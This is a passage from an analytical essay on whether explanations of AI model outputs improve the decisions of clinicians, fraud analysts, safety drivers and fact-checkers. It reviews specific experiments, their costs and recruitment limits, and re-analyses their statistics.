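Some obstacles would remain even with a generous budget, and the first is the limited number of specialists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 employed radiologists in the United States in May 2023, although its survey leaves out the self-employed and partners in some practices. To detect an effect as small as the one measured with sonographers, a study with two separate groups needs about 464 people. If one radiologist in 20 accepted an invitation, the researchers would have to invite 9,280, or 29% of those counted. A second team testing a similar tool a few months later would have to invite many of the same people. A study of this design would be impossible for a rare disease that only a few hundred doctors treat, whatever the budget.

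Researchers can greatly reduce the number of clinicians they need by having each one work in every arm and read more cases. They can also widen the definition of the intended user, as Kayser and colleagues reasonably did by including medical students. But a team that admitted students just to fill places in a study of a tool for consultants would be measuring U for a different group. Suh and colleagues found many papers whose participants were college students, and some with only two or three experts in the field.

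Clinicians also have little time to spare, and Babakov and colleagues attribute the small samples to their heavy workload. A hospital that releases a doctor for an hour has to find a replacement to see the patients, and money helps only if one is available. Online studies avoid this problem because participants can take part at home in the evening, but they are less closely supervised. In the X-ray study, 5.1% of answers took more than two minutes, and the researchers left these out of their analysis of speed because the participants had probably been interrupted.

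Clinicians' limited time also restricts what researchers can learn from a study. Clinicians may need weeks to learn when a tool tends to be wrong, and they may stop reading explanations that helped them on the first day. Kayser and colleagues acknowledge that a single session can't show such changes. Following the same 85 people through one session a month for six months would take 510 hours of their time instead of 85, and some would drop out.

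### Permission to run the study

Almost any study with human participants needs ethics approval, including the two that paid online volunteers $5 and £3, so this requirement alone does not explain why clinician studies are rare. Approval is harder to get for medical studies that use patients' records or affect patients' care.

A vignette study needs realistic cases, which usually come from real patients. Whoever holds the records must allow the researchers to use them and show them to participants. Published collections of anonymous images make permission easier to get, and invented patients don't require it. But a published X-ray may come without the notes, earlier scans and test results that a doctor would normally consult, so the cases that are easiest to get permission for may represent clinical work poorly.

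In a study in live care, the participants' mistakes can harm patients. In the invented hospital, the attribution lowered the new doctors' score from 76 correct decisions in 100 to 73. In an emergency department, those three extra errors would mean three more people getting the wrong treatment. An ethics board can reasonably ask for evidence that an explanation is safe before it allows such a trial, so the researchers may have to run a vignette study first, where errors harm no one, and then pay for both studies.

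### Who volunteers, and how long the result lasts

Kayser and colleagues warn that the doctors who chose to take part may differ from those who did not. Very few participants rated their familiarity with AI as very low. This could reflect confidence more than knowledge, but we would expect the same result if the invitation appealed mostly to doctors already interested in AI.

Self-selection can change the estimate of U considerably. Suppose that 30% of the doctors in a hospital are interested in AI, and that an explanation raises their accuracy by 4 percentage points because they study it carefully. The other 70% only glance at it and lose 1 point. For the whole hospital,

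U = 0.30 × 4 − 0.70 × 1 = +0.5 points

If interested doctors make up 80% of the volunteers, the study will instead find

U = 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 1 = +3.0 points

which is six times too high. Assigning the volunteers to displays at random does not help, since every group then contains the same excess of enthusiasts. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way only makes the wrong answer more precise. Higher pay may attract some of the uninterested doctors, but it can also attract people who want to finish quickly. A better remedy is to persuade whole departments to take part, which requires the cooperation of hospital managers and a much longer period of preparation.

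Even a good estimate may not last, because developers retrain models, replace them and redesign their displays. Suh and colleagues compare explanations with new drugs, which no company may sell without clinical trials, however sound the biology seems. This is a fair argument for testing, but a drug keeps the same chemical formula after its trial. A newer model than the one in the X-ray study would probably make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot or come with more persuasive text. Researchers can recalculate the results for a lower error rate only if clinicians respond to the new mistakes as they did to the old ones.

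A developer who tests one display and later switches to another cannot assume that doctors will trust the tool as before, even if the model stays the same. Participants in the X-ray study judged the version with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate on average than the version with text, although both were equally accurate.

Repeating a study costs less than running the first one because the software already exists and the reference diagnoses for the X-rays remain valid. The radiologists would still have to rate the new explanations, and the researchers would need new participants who had not seen the images. With one month of staff time, the assumptions above give $3,876 + $4,152 + $8,000, or about $16,000. A tool that changes twice a year would therefore require $32,000 and 170 more clinicians annually. Few developers could keep this up, so they need to decide which changes require a new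 study. A change to the colours of a chart probably doesn't justify recruiting another 85 people, but replacing the model that writes the explanations may well. Some researchers use simulated users as a cheaper way to screen changes.

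## What have studies with clinicians found?

Existing studies suggest that explanations usually add little to a model's advice. The advice often raises or lowers clinicians' accuracy by several percentage points, while the explanation typically adds a point or two, which could be due to chance. There are exceptions, and some studies were too small to detect a worthwhile benefit.

### Can clinicians spot a biased model?

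A common argument for explaining a model's output is that doctors could then see when the model relies on something irrelevant. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The University of Michigan describes the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

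The researchers gave each clinician nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, test results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a long-term lung disease) each were to be the cause. Two cases came without advice. Six came with a model's rating for the three diseases, and about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a saliency map of the X-ray.

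The rating came from a reasonably accurate model in three of those six cases, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its saliency maps highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of age that is unrelated to pneumonia.

| | Accuracy | Change from no advice (points) | Margin of error |
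|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 73.0% | | |
| Sound model, advice alone | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model, advice and saliency map | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, advice alone | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, advice and saliency map | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the sound model, U is +1.5 points, with a margin of roughly −2 to +5, calculated from the published margins. With the biased model, U is +2.3 points, with a margin of −2.7 to +7.2. Both gains could be due to chance.

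The second result still limits how much the saliency maps could have helped. If they had let clinicians fully correct for the bias, accuracy would have returned to about 73%, a gain of 11.3 points. The margin of error extends only to a gain of 7.2 points. The maps may have prevented some of the loss or none of it, but even on the most favourable reading, more than a third of it remained.

Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of bone must work out that the model is relying on the patient's age, decide how far to discount its rating, and then make the diagnosis without it. Three biased cases also give a clinician very little chance to learn how a model tends to fail.

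Biased advice did about four times as much harm as sound advice did good. On these figures, clinicians would do better without unexplained advice if the bias affected more than about one patient in five (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20). With saliency maps, the threshold would rise to about one in three, a real improvement in safety, but this depends on two gains that may not exist.

### Faithful saliency maps for brain tumours

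A saliency map could fail to help because it misrepresents the model. To reduce this risk, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues compared 16 methods of making the maps and chose the one most faithful to their model (*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, 2024). The model used MRI scans to classify gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade.

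Thirty-five Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, were asked to read 25 scans each. For every scan, they gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction and could change their answer, then saw the saliency map and answered a third time. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. Over 25 scans, the average doctor got 1.3 more answers right with the prediction and a further 0.2 with the map, which is one extra correct answer for every five doctors.

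The p-value for that last step is 0.35. If that comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the true effect probably lies between a loss of about 1 point and a gain of about 2.5 points, so a large benefit seems unlikely, at least for this kind of map and this task.

The model alone graded 22 of the 25 scans correctly, or 88%, so the neurosurgeons did about as well as if they had copied its answers. They changed their own answers only when they disagreed with the model. To do clearly better than the model, they would have had to catch some of its three mistakes, and Jin and colleagues think the maps gave them too little information to do that. A map marked a region of the brain but did not name a clinical feature or give a reason. An odd-looking map was also not a reliable sign that the model was wrong. The doctors rated how well each map agreed with their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 10.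 In two of the published examples, they gave 3.1 to the map for a scan the model had graded correctly and 4.1 to the map for one it had graded incorrectly.

The design may have hidden some benefit. Doctors who have just answered the same question twice may be reluctant to change their minds again. The researchers also excluded doctors who scored 55% or less unaided, to remove people who were guessing or lacked the expertise, and those doctors might have had the most to gain. On the other hand, only 35 of the 236 eligible doctors they contacted took part, and most of those who gave their opinion of AI were interested in or excited by it.

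### Individual differences in estimating fetal age

The study by Nicolson and colleagues shows how much variation an average can hide. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head, judging 65 images in each of three sittings at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first sitting, saw a model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of earlier scans of fetuses of known age.

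The clinicians' average error in estimating a fetus's age was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation as well. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring its head, and none of those in the study had been trained to judge it by eye.

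In the third sitting, six clinicians improved and four got worse. The changes ranged from 7.1 days less error to 4.6 days more, and the individual records suggest several different reasons:

- One clinician's error fell by 7.1 days while agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%. The explanation seems to have persuaded this person to follow a model that was better at the task.
- Another also improved by 7.1 days but agreed with the model on only 37% of images, up from 29%. This clinician wrote that the explanations showed where to look, although they were sometimes "completely off".
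- A third lost interest in the model because of the explanations and stopped revealing its estimates. This clinician's error grew by 4.4 days.

Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. But with ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor. Some of the variation may also be chance, because a person's average error would change a little between any two sittings. A further sitting without explanations would have measured that change. It would also have helped to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice, since everyone saw the explanations last.

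Nicolson and colleagues report a p-value of 0.6 for the last step, but their test treats the second and third sittings as if different people had done them. Comparing each clinician with themselves is more sensitive. The ten published changes show an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a margin of error from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. This still isn't evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show that the explanations did nothing either, because the range includes an improvement more than half as large as the one from the model's estimate. With this much variation between people, a study would need about 80 clinicians to reliably detect an average improvement of 1.4 days.

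The explanations didn't make the clinicians more comfortable with using machine learning for this task in their own practice either. They rated their comfort at 4.3 out of 5 before the study and 3.5 afterwards. One wrote that proof of the model's accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

### Advice on antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients, a task that involved no images. Each clinician saw five scenarios without a recommendation, eight with a good one and four with a poor one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, which let them control when the advice was wrong.

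The advice came with one of three explanations or none. A feature list named four aspects of the patient's history that contributed to the prediction. Rules of thumb from two experts linked the patient's symptoms to suitable drugs, such as a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The third was a placebo, a sentence that named only the type of diagnostic code behind the recommendations. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored every possible choice as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the table gives the clinicians' average scores.

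| | Good advice | Poor advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any advice, the clinicians scored 0.357. Jacobs and colleagues report that poor advice with a feature list led to significantly worse choices than no advice, but this doesn't prove that the feature list did the harm. Poor advice without an explanation had already lowered the score by 0.059, and the feature list lowered it by a further 0.036, which is well within the margin of error. The score for good advice was also 0.037 lower with the placebo, a sentence that told clinicians nothing about the patient, than without it. Since a sentence with no information can appear to have an effect of that size, a drop of 0.036 is poor evidence against the feature list.

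Always taking the advice would have given a score of 0.667. The clinicians scored 0.356 with advice, almost the same as without it, because they mostly chose something else. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning picked the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who called themselves extremely familiar picked it 5% of the time. The researchers had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn to trust any one model. Under these conditions, even a very good explanation would have had little chance of improving decisions.

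### Acceptance and trust

Explanations can make clinicians more willing to accept advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients awaiting surgery, before and after seeing a clinical decision support system's advice. The researchers compared the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with both SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Acceptance was highest when the clinical explanation was included, and clinicians who accepted more of the advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

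One likely reason is that SHAP takes some learning. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and several others found the units unclear until an interviewer explained them. Clinicians can understand a written clinical reason without that help, but such a reason can accompany bad advice just as easily as good advice.

The evidence that explanations raise trust is weak. All ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed had at least a moderate risk of bias. Of the five that found an increase in trust, one did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Another surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered a model's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This may only show that people who like a tool rate it highly on every question.

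In one of the studies with mixed results, Naiseh and colleagues examined both trust and behaviour among 41 physicians and pharmacists making decisions about chemotherapy. The participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

Clinicians may not notice such effects. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, one that marked the relevant part of the image and one that showed similar images from earlier cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians each read eight X-rays with a simulated assistant about as accurate as an expert. The kind of explanation affected their diagnostic performance and their trust, even when they were unaware of it. The comparison does not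 show how much either kind adds to advice given without an explanation.

### What the reviews count

Reviews of this research can look much more encouraging than the individual experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies, 34 of which measured the effect on clinicians' decisions. The reviewers count 23 of those 34 (68%) as showing an improvement.

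Many of these improvements may have little to do with explanations. The reviewers accepted comparisons with either advice without an explanation or no advice, and a comparison with no advice also includes the effect of the model's advice itself. For example, they count the neurosurgeon study among the improvements, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although they correctly note elsewhere that the saliency maps brought no significant improvement beyond the prediction.

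The next table splits the total gain in several studies, including the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which American radiologists received GPT-4's diagnoses. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Task | Explained advice compared with no advice | Due to the advice | Added by the explanation (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, sound model | +4.4 points | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | −9.1 points | −11.3 | +2.3 |
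| Brain tumours | +6.0 points | +5.2 | +0.8 |
| Fetal age | 9.2 days less error | 7.8 days | 1.4 days |
| Antidepressants, good advice, feature list | +0.040 | +0.037 | +0.003 |
| Radiology, step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | +5.0 | +7.2 |

In four of the five rows with a positive total, the advice accounts for most of the gain. Only the last value of U is clearly different from zero, and some of that may come from GPT-4's better diagnoses when it reasoned step by step.

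The quality of the studies is also a problem. The imaging review rates only eight of the 51 at low risk of bias, and 33 had ten or fewer clinicians. The largest of the eight tested 118 people who weren't medical experts, although the review was meant to include only studies with healthcare professionals. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians for their opinions, so it could not measure any effect on diagnosis.

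Three of the eight studies are more relevant to decisions, and none of them supports the 68% figure. One is the neurosurgeon study. In the second, by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer and became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. In the third, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians a model's readings of chest X-rays, with saliency maps, while they were caring for patients with suspected COVID-19, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The review leaves out the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues and Jabbour's experiment, both larger than most of the studies it includes.

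A broader review has the same difficulty. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 121 reported positive results. Of the 140, 54 did not directly compare people working alone with people working with AI. The others usually used a clinician without AI as the baseline, so they measured the effect of the whole tool. Of 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these made the output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that the format mattered and that some formats took more mental effort or encouraged over-reliance, so some studies reported both. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the share of positive results as an estimate of how well such tools work.

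### How to read the null results

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that an explanation has no effect, or that the study could not detect one. The brain tumour study makes a gain above about 2.5 points unlikely, and Jabbour's experiment shows that saliency maps don't fully protect clinicians from a biased model. The fetal age study is too small to rule out a worthwhile improvement.

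Even a study with a narrow margin of error can miss a benefit that matters. Suppose a saliency map had helped the neurosurgeons catch an additional one in ten of the model's mistakes. With three mistakes per doctor, this would have added 0.3 correct answers over 25 scans, or 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, well within the study's margin. If a hospital used the same model on 10,000 scans, it would make about 1,200 mistakes, and doctors would catch 120 more of them. Researchers who want to know whether explanations help clinicians catch errors therefore have to show them many more errors than most studies do.

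Opposite effects can also cancel out. Some of the clinicians estimating fetal age improved and others got worse. Kayser and colleagues found that effects also varied across cases. Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the advice and did harm when it didn't. An average near zero describes these effects poorly, but it is still the right figure for a hospital that has to show everyone the same display.

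In other studies, the explanation had little chance to change clinicians' decisions. Carlile's emergency physicians kept to their own diagnoses, and the clinicians choosing antidepressants mostly ignored the recommendations. Two of the clinicians estimating fetal age agreed with the model on every image, both before and after they saw explanations. Physicians and pharmacists interviewed by Naiseh and colleagues, whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, said they skipped explanations that were complicated, slowed them down or contained nothing new. Some read them only to confirm what they already thought.

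The most reasonable conclusion is that a standard saliency map or feature list adds at most a few percentage points to the accuracy of clinicians who already have good advice, and that it is not a reliable way to protect patients from a bad model. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues similarly found that neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions among 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. The imaging review mentions this experiment but leaves it out of its counts because the explanations were designed by hand. The conclusion applies to first encounters with a tool, since none of the review's 51 studies examined whether clinicians learn to use explanations better over time.

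### Where explanations have helped

The more promising results mostly come from explanations that give clinicians something to compare or reasoning to assess. The imaging review describes an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap laid over the model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and the specialists benefited most. In another experiment by Cabitza's group, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. The reviewers suggest that people have to think to compare alternatives but can just glance at a highlighted region. This agrees with the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates.

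These studies were small, however, and physicians in the dermatology experiment did no better with similar images than with unexplained advice. Three studies of prostate scans were also small. Ten radiologists in one study found saliency maps untrustworthy and of no clinical use, and ten in another detected tumours no better with them. Seven radiologists in a third study scored the scans more accurately with interactive explanations that referred to recognised medical features. The results suggest that the type of explanation matters, but the studies also differed in their models and designs.

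Explanations may be more useful to clinicians working outside their specialty. Gaube and colleagues found that marks on an X-ray improved the diagnoses of emergency and internal medicine doctors but not those of radiologists. This may be because the marks helped less practised readers see where to look, which radiologists already knew.

The largest gain came from step-by-step reasoning written by a language model, GPT-4, in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. Other radiologists in that experiment saw a list of five possible diagnoses, a format that doctors use among themselves. The list increased the risk that they would follow incorrect suggestions, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary on the website HealthManagement.org. Step-by-step reasoning led to more appropriate reliance on the model, perhaps because a reader can find the point at which an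 argument goes wrong.

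## Does the same hold for other high-stakes decisions?

Fraud review resembles diagnosis in that a model gives a risk score, a trained person with little time makes the decision, and mistakes in either direction do harm. For online card payments, software approves the safest transactions and declines the riskiest. Analysts check the rest, using the addresses, the items bought, the customer's device and the card's history. Researchers have twice tested explanations with the same three analysts and reached different conclusions.

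### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

For *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues recruited three professional analysts who already knew the fraud detection system. The analysts judged 1,300 past transactions in three stages: 200 with only the transaction data, 200 with the data and the model's score, and 900 with the data, the score and a feature attribution. Each attribution listed the six most important inputs and came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees), with 300 transactions for each method. The researchers chose the sample so that half the transactions were fraudulent.

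The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% when an explanation was added. They were also slowest with the data alone, taking 59.5 seconds per transaction compared with 44.6 with the score. Jesus and colleagues report the 11-point fall in accuracy as significant, but its p-value was 0.08 and they used a threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%. The partial recovery with explanations was not significant even at 10%. A company that relied only on these averages would hide the score or, if it needed the speed, add explanations to recover some of the lost accuracy.

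In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues studied the same analysts at the same merchant, using transactions the analysts had not seen. This time 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, the true rate among those that analysts review. The analysts could also escalate a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two placebo arms showed explanations made of randomly chosen inputs or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Each of the seven arms had 500 transactions.

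The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money. From purchase records and the analysts' advice, they estimated that blocking a legitimate purchase costs the merchant 0.8 times its value, because the merchant may lose both the sale and the customer. Approving a fraud costs three times its value. A legitimate purchase that goes through earns four times its value, including the customer's later purchases. The share of possible revenue that the analysts lose is then

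revenue lost = (0.8 × value of blocked legitimate purchases + 3 × value of approved frauds) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

The table shows the results of both studies. The second column shows what the first study's accuracy would be if 15% of its sample were fraud, calculated from the share of frauds the analysts caught and the share of legitimate purchases they blocked.

| Display | First study: accuracy | First study: recalculated | Second study: accuracy | Second study: revenue lost | Second study: seconds |
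|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant inputs | | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

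In the second study, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy or revenue. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts significantly, by 16 and 14 seconds. The analysts rated the information much lower when the explanations were nonsense placebos, but their decisions were about as good as with real explanations.

Their confidence was again a poor indicator of their performance. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the display with the largest losses.

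### Why the conclusion changed

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every transaction in the second study would be right 85% of the time, which is more accurate than any arm. If all purchases had the same value, that analyst would lose (0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4) = 13.2% of the revenue, which is worse than any arm. LIME had the highest accuracy in the second study and also the greatest loss. It was more accurate because fewer legitimate purchases were blocked, but at these costs a merchant would have to avoid blocking almost four legitimate purchases to make up for one missed fraud of the same value.

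Once the fraud rate is corrected, as in the recalculated column, the two studies agree closely on the data alone and differ by less than 3 points on each kind of explanation. They disagree widely only on the score without an explanation, at 72.1% and 82.2%. Explanations looked helpful in the first study mainly because the analysts did so badly in that arm, where they also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the scores were too close to the threshold to be informative, but the second study used transactions from the same range and found that the score helped. The recalculation assumes that analysts behave the same way whatever the fraud rate. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect they don't, because people who expect little fraud may do badly when half of the cases are fraudulent.

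Amarasinghe and colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast. They write that explanations were credited with a statistically significant gain in accuracy in the first study, but Jesus and colleagues say that the gain over the score alone was not significant. A fairer summary is that the first study found a possible benefit and the second, with more transactions and better controls, did not replicate it.

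Realism weakens the second design, because at a 15% fraud rate 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds, half as many as in each explanation arm of the first study. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations. This difference could be chance, but if it is real, explanations caused the analysts to miss about eight more frauds in every 75. A study that kept the true fraud rate would need several times as many transactions to establish whether the difference is real.

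The arms also came in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the nonsense placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations before they reached the placebos. They also received no feedback on their mistakes. They regularly get such feedback at work, and it might have taught them when an explanation is worth reading.

The second result is consistent with a meta-analysis cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the predictions brought no further improvement. In the paper's own experiment, however, explanations did raise accuracy among 240 online participants, though they were judging the prices of used cars.

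### Self-driving cars

Predicting what a model will do is a poor substitute for a doctor's real task, but it is a large part of a safety driver's job. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car to take over when it makes a mistake, and has to act before the car does.

Eoin Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, tested explanations for this purpose in a study that *Nature* published in September 2026. Their system, CW-Net, translates the internal signals of the car's planner, the model that chooses its path, into concepts such as "close to cyclist". The final part of the planner must use those concepts to choose what the car does, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The explanation is therefore part of the computation, unlike a SHAP chart, which software works out afterwards. In Motional's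 own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%.

On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The display gave "close to cyclist" a low value, and the driver became more careful. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the researchers later found that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner could not use that information, and a backup braking system had been stopping the car. In another test, the driver blamed a traffic cone for the stops. The display indicated a stopped vehicle that did not exist, and the car kept stopping after the researchers removed the cone.

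The inference was easier for the driver than for the clinicians who saw saliency maps from the biased pneumonia model. The mismatch was obvious because the display named the concept in words and the cyclist was in plain view. But two incidents on a track show only that such a discovery is possible.

The larger tests took place online. One had 39 participants, including nine experts from Motional. The other had 99 and compared the concepts with a display of the car's speed and steering, which makes it less likely that people did better just because they had something extra to look at. Kenny and colleagues found that the concepts improved people's predictions, including those of surprising events. It is unknown whether drivers would intervene sooner or have fewer crashes. Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and on the road they may have only a second or two.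 Tomov adds that the researchers used an early planner with notable gaps, so there were more errors for the display to reveal than there would be with a better planner.

### Fact-checking

Fact-checking software may be intended for professionals or ordinary readers. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 208 online workers, who each judged eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, the workers saw a language model's verdict of true or false and its level of certainty, and could open the two documents it had relied on. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw the verdict and certainty restated without reasons. The researchers balanced right and wrong advice, and high and low certainty, across each person's claims.

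In every condition, the workers named the documents as their most useful source of information. They opened the documents less often when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. Workers who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents. The fraud analysts similarly wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the transaction's data.

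Warren and colleagues changed the task while preparing their experiment, and the change is as informative as the result. They first asked people to decide whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, participants often read the documents and ignored the model, since they could answer without it. In terms of U, they had little use for the advice. The researchers therefore asked people to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. This made people attend to the model, but it also means the experiment doesn't measure whether explanations help people judge claims.

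The experiment also hid the documents' sources so that familiar names wouldn't influence the answers, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were. The results therefore apply better to a reader who meets an unfamiliar claim than to professional fact-checkers, who depend heavily on a source's credibility.

### What makes a study feasible

The table compares these fields with medicine and with lending, where a bank might use a model to decide who gets a loan.

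| Field | Access to professionals | When the right answer is known | Cost of an error | Is the affected person also a user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Scattered over many hospitals, with little free time | After a biopsy or follow-up, sometimes never | Harm to a patient | Sometimes, through the doctor |
| Fraud review | Few, but their employer wants the tool | When the cardholder disputes the charge | Money | No |
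| Self-driving cars | Few, but the developer employs them | Within seconds | A crash | Yes, if passengers see the display |
| Fact-checking | Few professionals, many readers | Before the study, if it uses checked claims | A false belief spreads | Yes, if readers use the tool |
| Lending | The bank employs them | After months or years, and only for approved loans | A bad debt or an unfair refusal | Yes, the applicant |

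Studies outside medicine are also short of professionals. The fraud studies had three, the online driving study had nine, and the fact-checking experiment had none. Companies that employ their users have an advantage, though, because they can make the study part of the working day. Based on the times in the second fraud study, the 3,500 decisions took about 45 hours, or 15 hours per analyst, excluding the ten minutes that the researchers added for each escalation.

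Those three analysts are far too few to show how fraud analysts in general respond to SHAP, but they were all the analysts the partner organisation had. A hospital department could likewise test a tool on its own doctors. The result would apply to that department, which may be enough for it to decide whether to switch the explanations on.

A greater advantage of fraud review is that cardholders provide reference answers for free when they dispute charges, while the X-ray study needed three radiologists. But the merchant gets these answers only for purchases it approved. Lenders have the same problem in a worse form, since a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay. Courts face it too when they use a model to decide whom to release before trial, because nobody can observe whether a person kept in jail would have returned for the hearing.

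Whether researchers can move from past cases to live ones depends on how much harm an error would do. A merchant could run a live test on small purchases, showing explanations for a random half of them and counting the losses, which it can afford. A car company can let a real car fail with a driver at the wheel on an empty track. Hospitals have no similarly easy way to limit harm in live care.

When the person affected by a decision also uses the explanation, a study with professionals isn't enough. An explanation might help a loan officer spot a mistake but not show the applicant what to change before applying again. Testing it with applicants would require a second study with a different measure of performance, but participants would be cheap to recruit because applicants are ordinary members of the public. In fraud review, the merchant has good reason to tell the affected person nothing,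 since thieves could use a detailed explanation to learn what to avoid.

Most of the difficulties in medicine also occur in other fields. Drivers have only seconds to decide, loan officers have to justify their decisions, and banks hold confidential records. Medicine is unusual in combining these difficulties, and especially in needing people from the same scarce group twice. Researchers who test a diagnostic tool often need specialists to establish the right answers before they can recruit other clinicians to be tested against those answers.

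## Can simulated users replace clinicians?

Simulated users can help researchers choose which explanations to test with clinicians, but nobody has shown that they can replace clinicians. A simulated user is a computer model that answers a study's questions in place of a human participant. Researchers either train a small model on the study's task or prompt a general language model to respond as a participant would. Both cost far less than a group of specialists and can work through thousands of cases in an afternoon.

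### Training a model to take the test

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced a method called SimEvals. It has three steps:

1. The researchers turn the planned study into a dataset. Each example contains what a participant would see in one question, such as a case, a prediction and a SHAP explanation, together with the correct answer.
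2. They train a model, called the agent, to work out the correct answer from that material. This corresponds to the practice questions at the start of a human study.
3. They test the agent on new examples and record how often it is right.

They repeat this with a new agent for each kind of explanation and for no explanation. If the agent given one kind scores much higher than the others, that kind contains more usable information about the answer.

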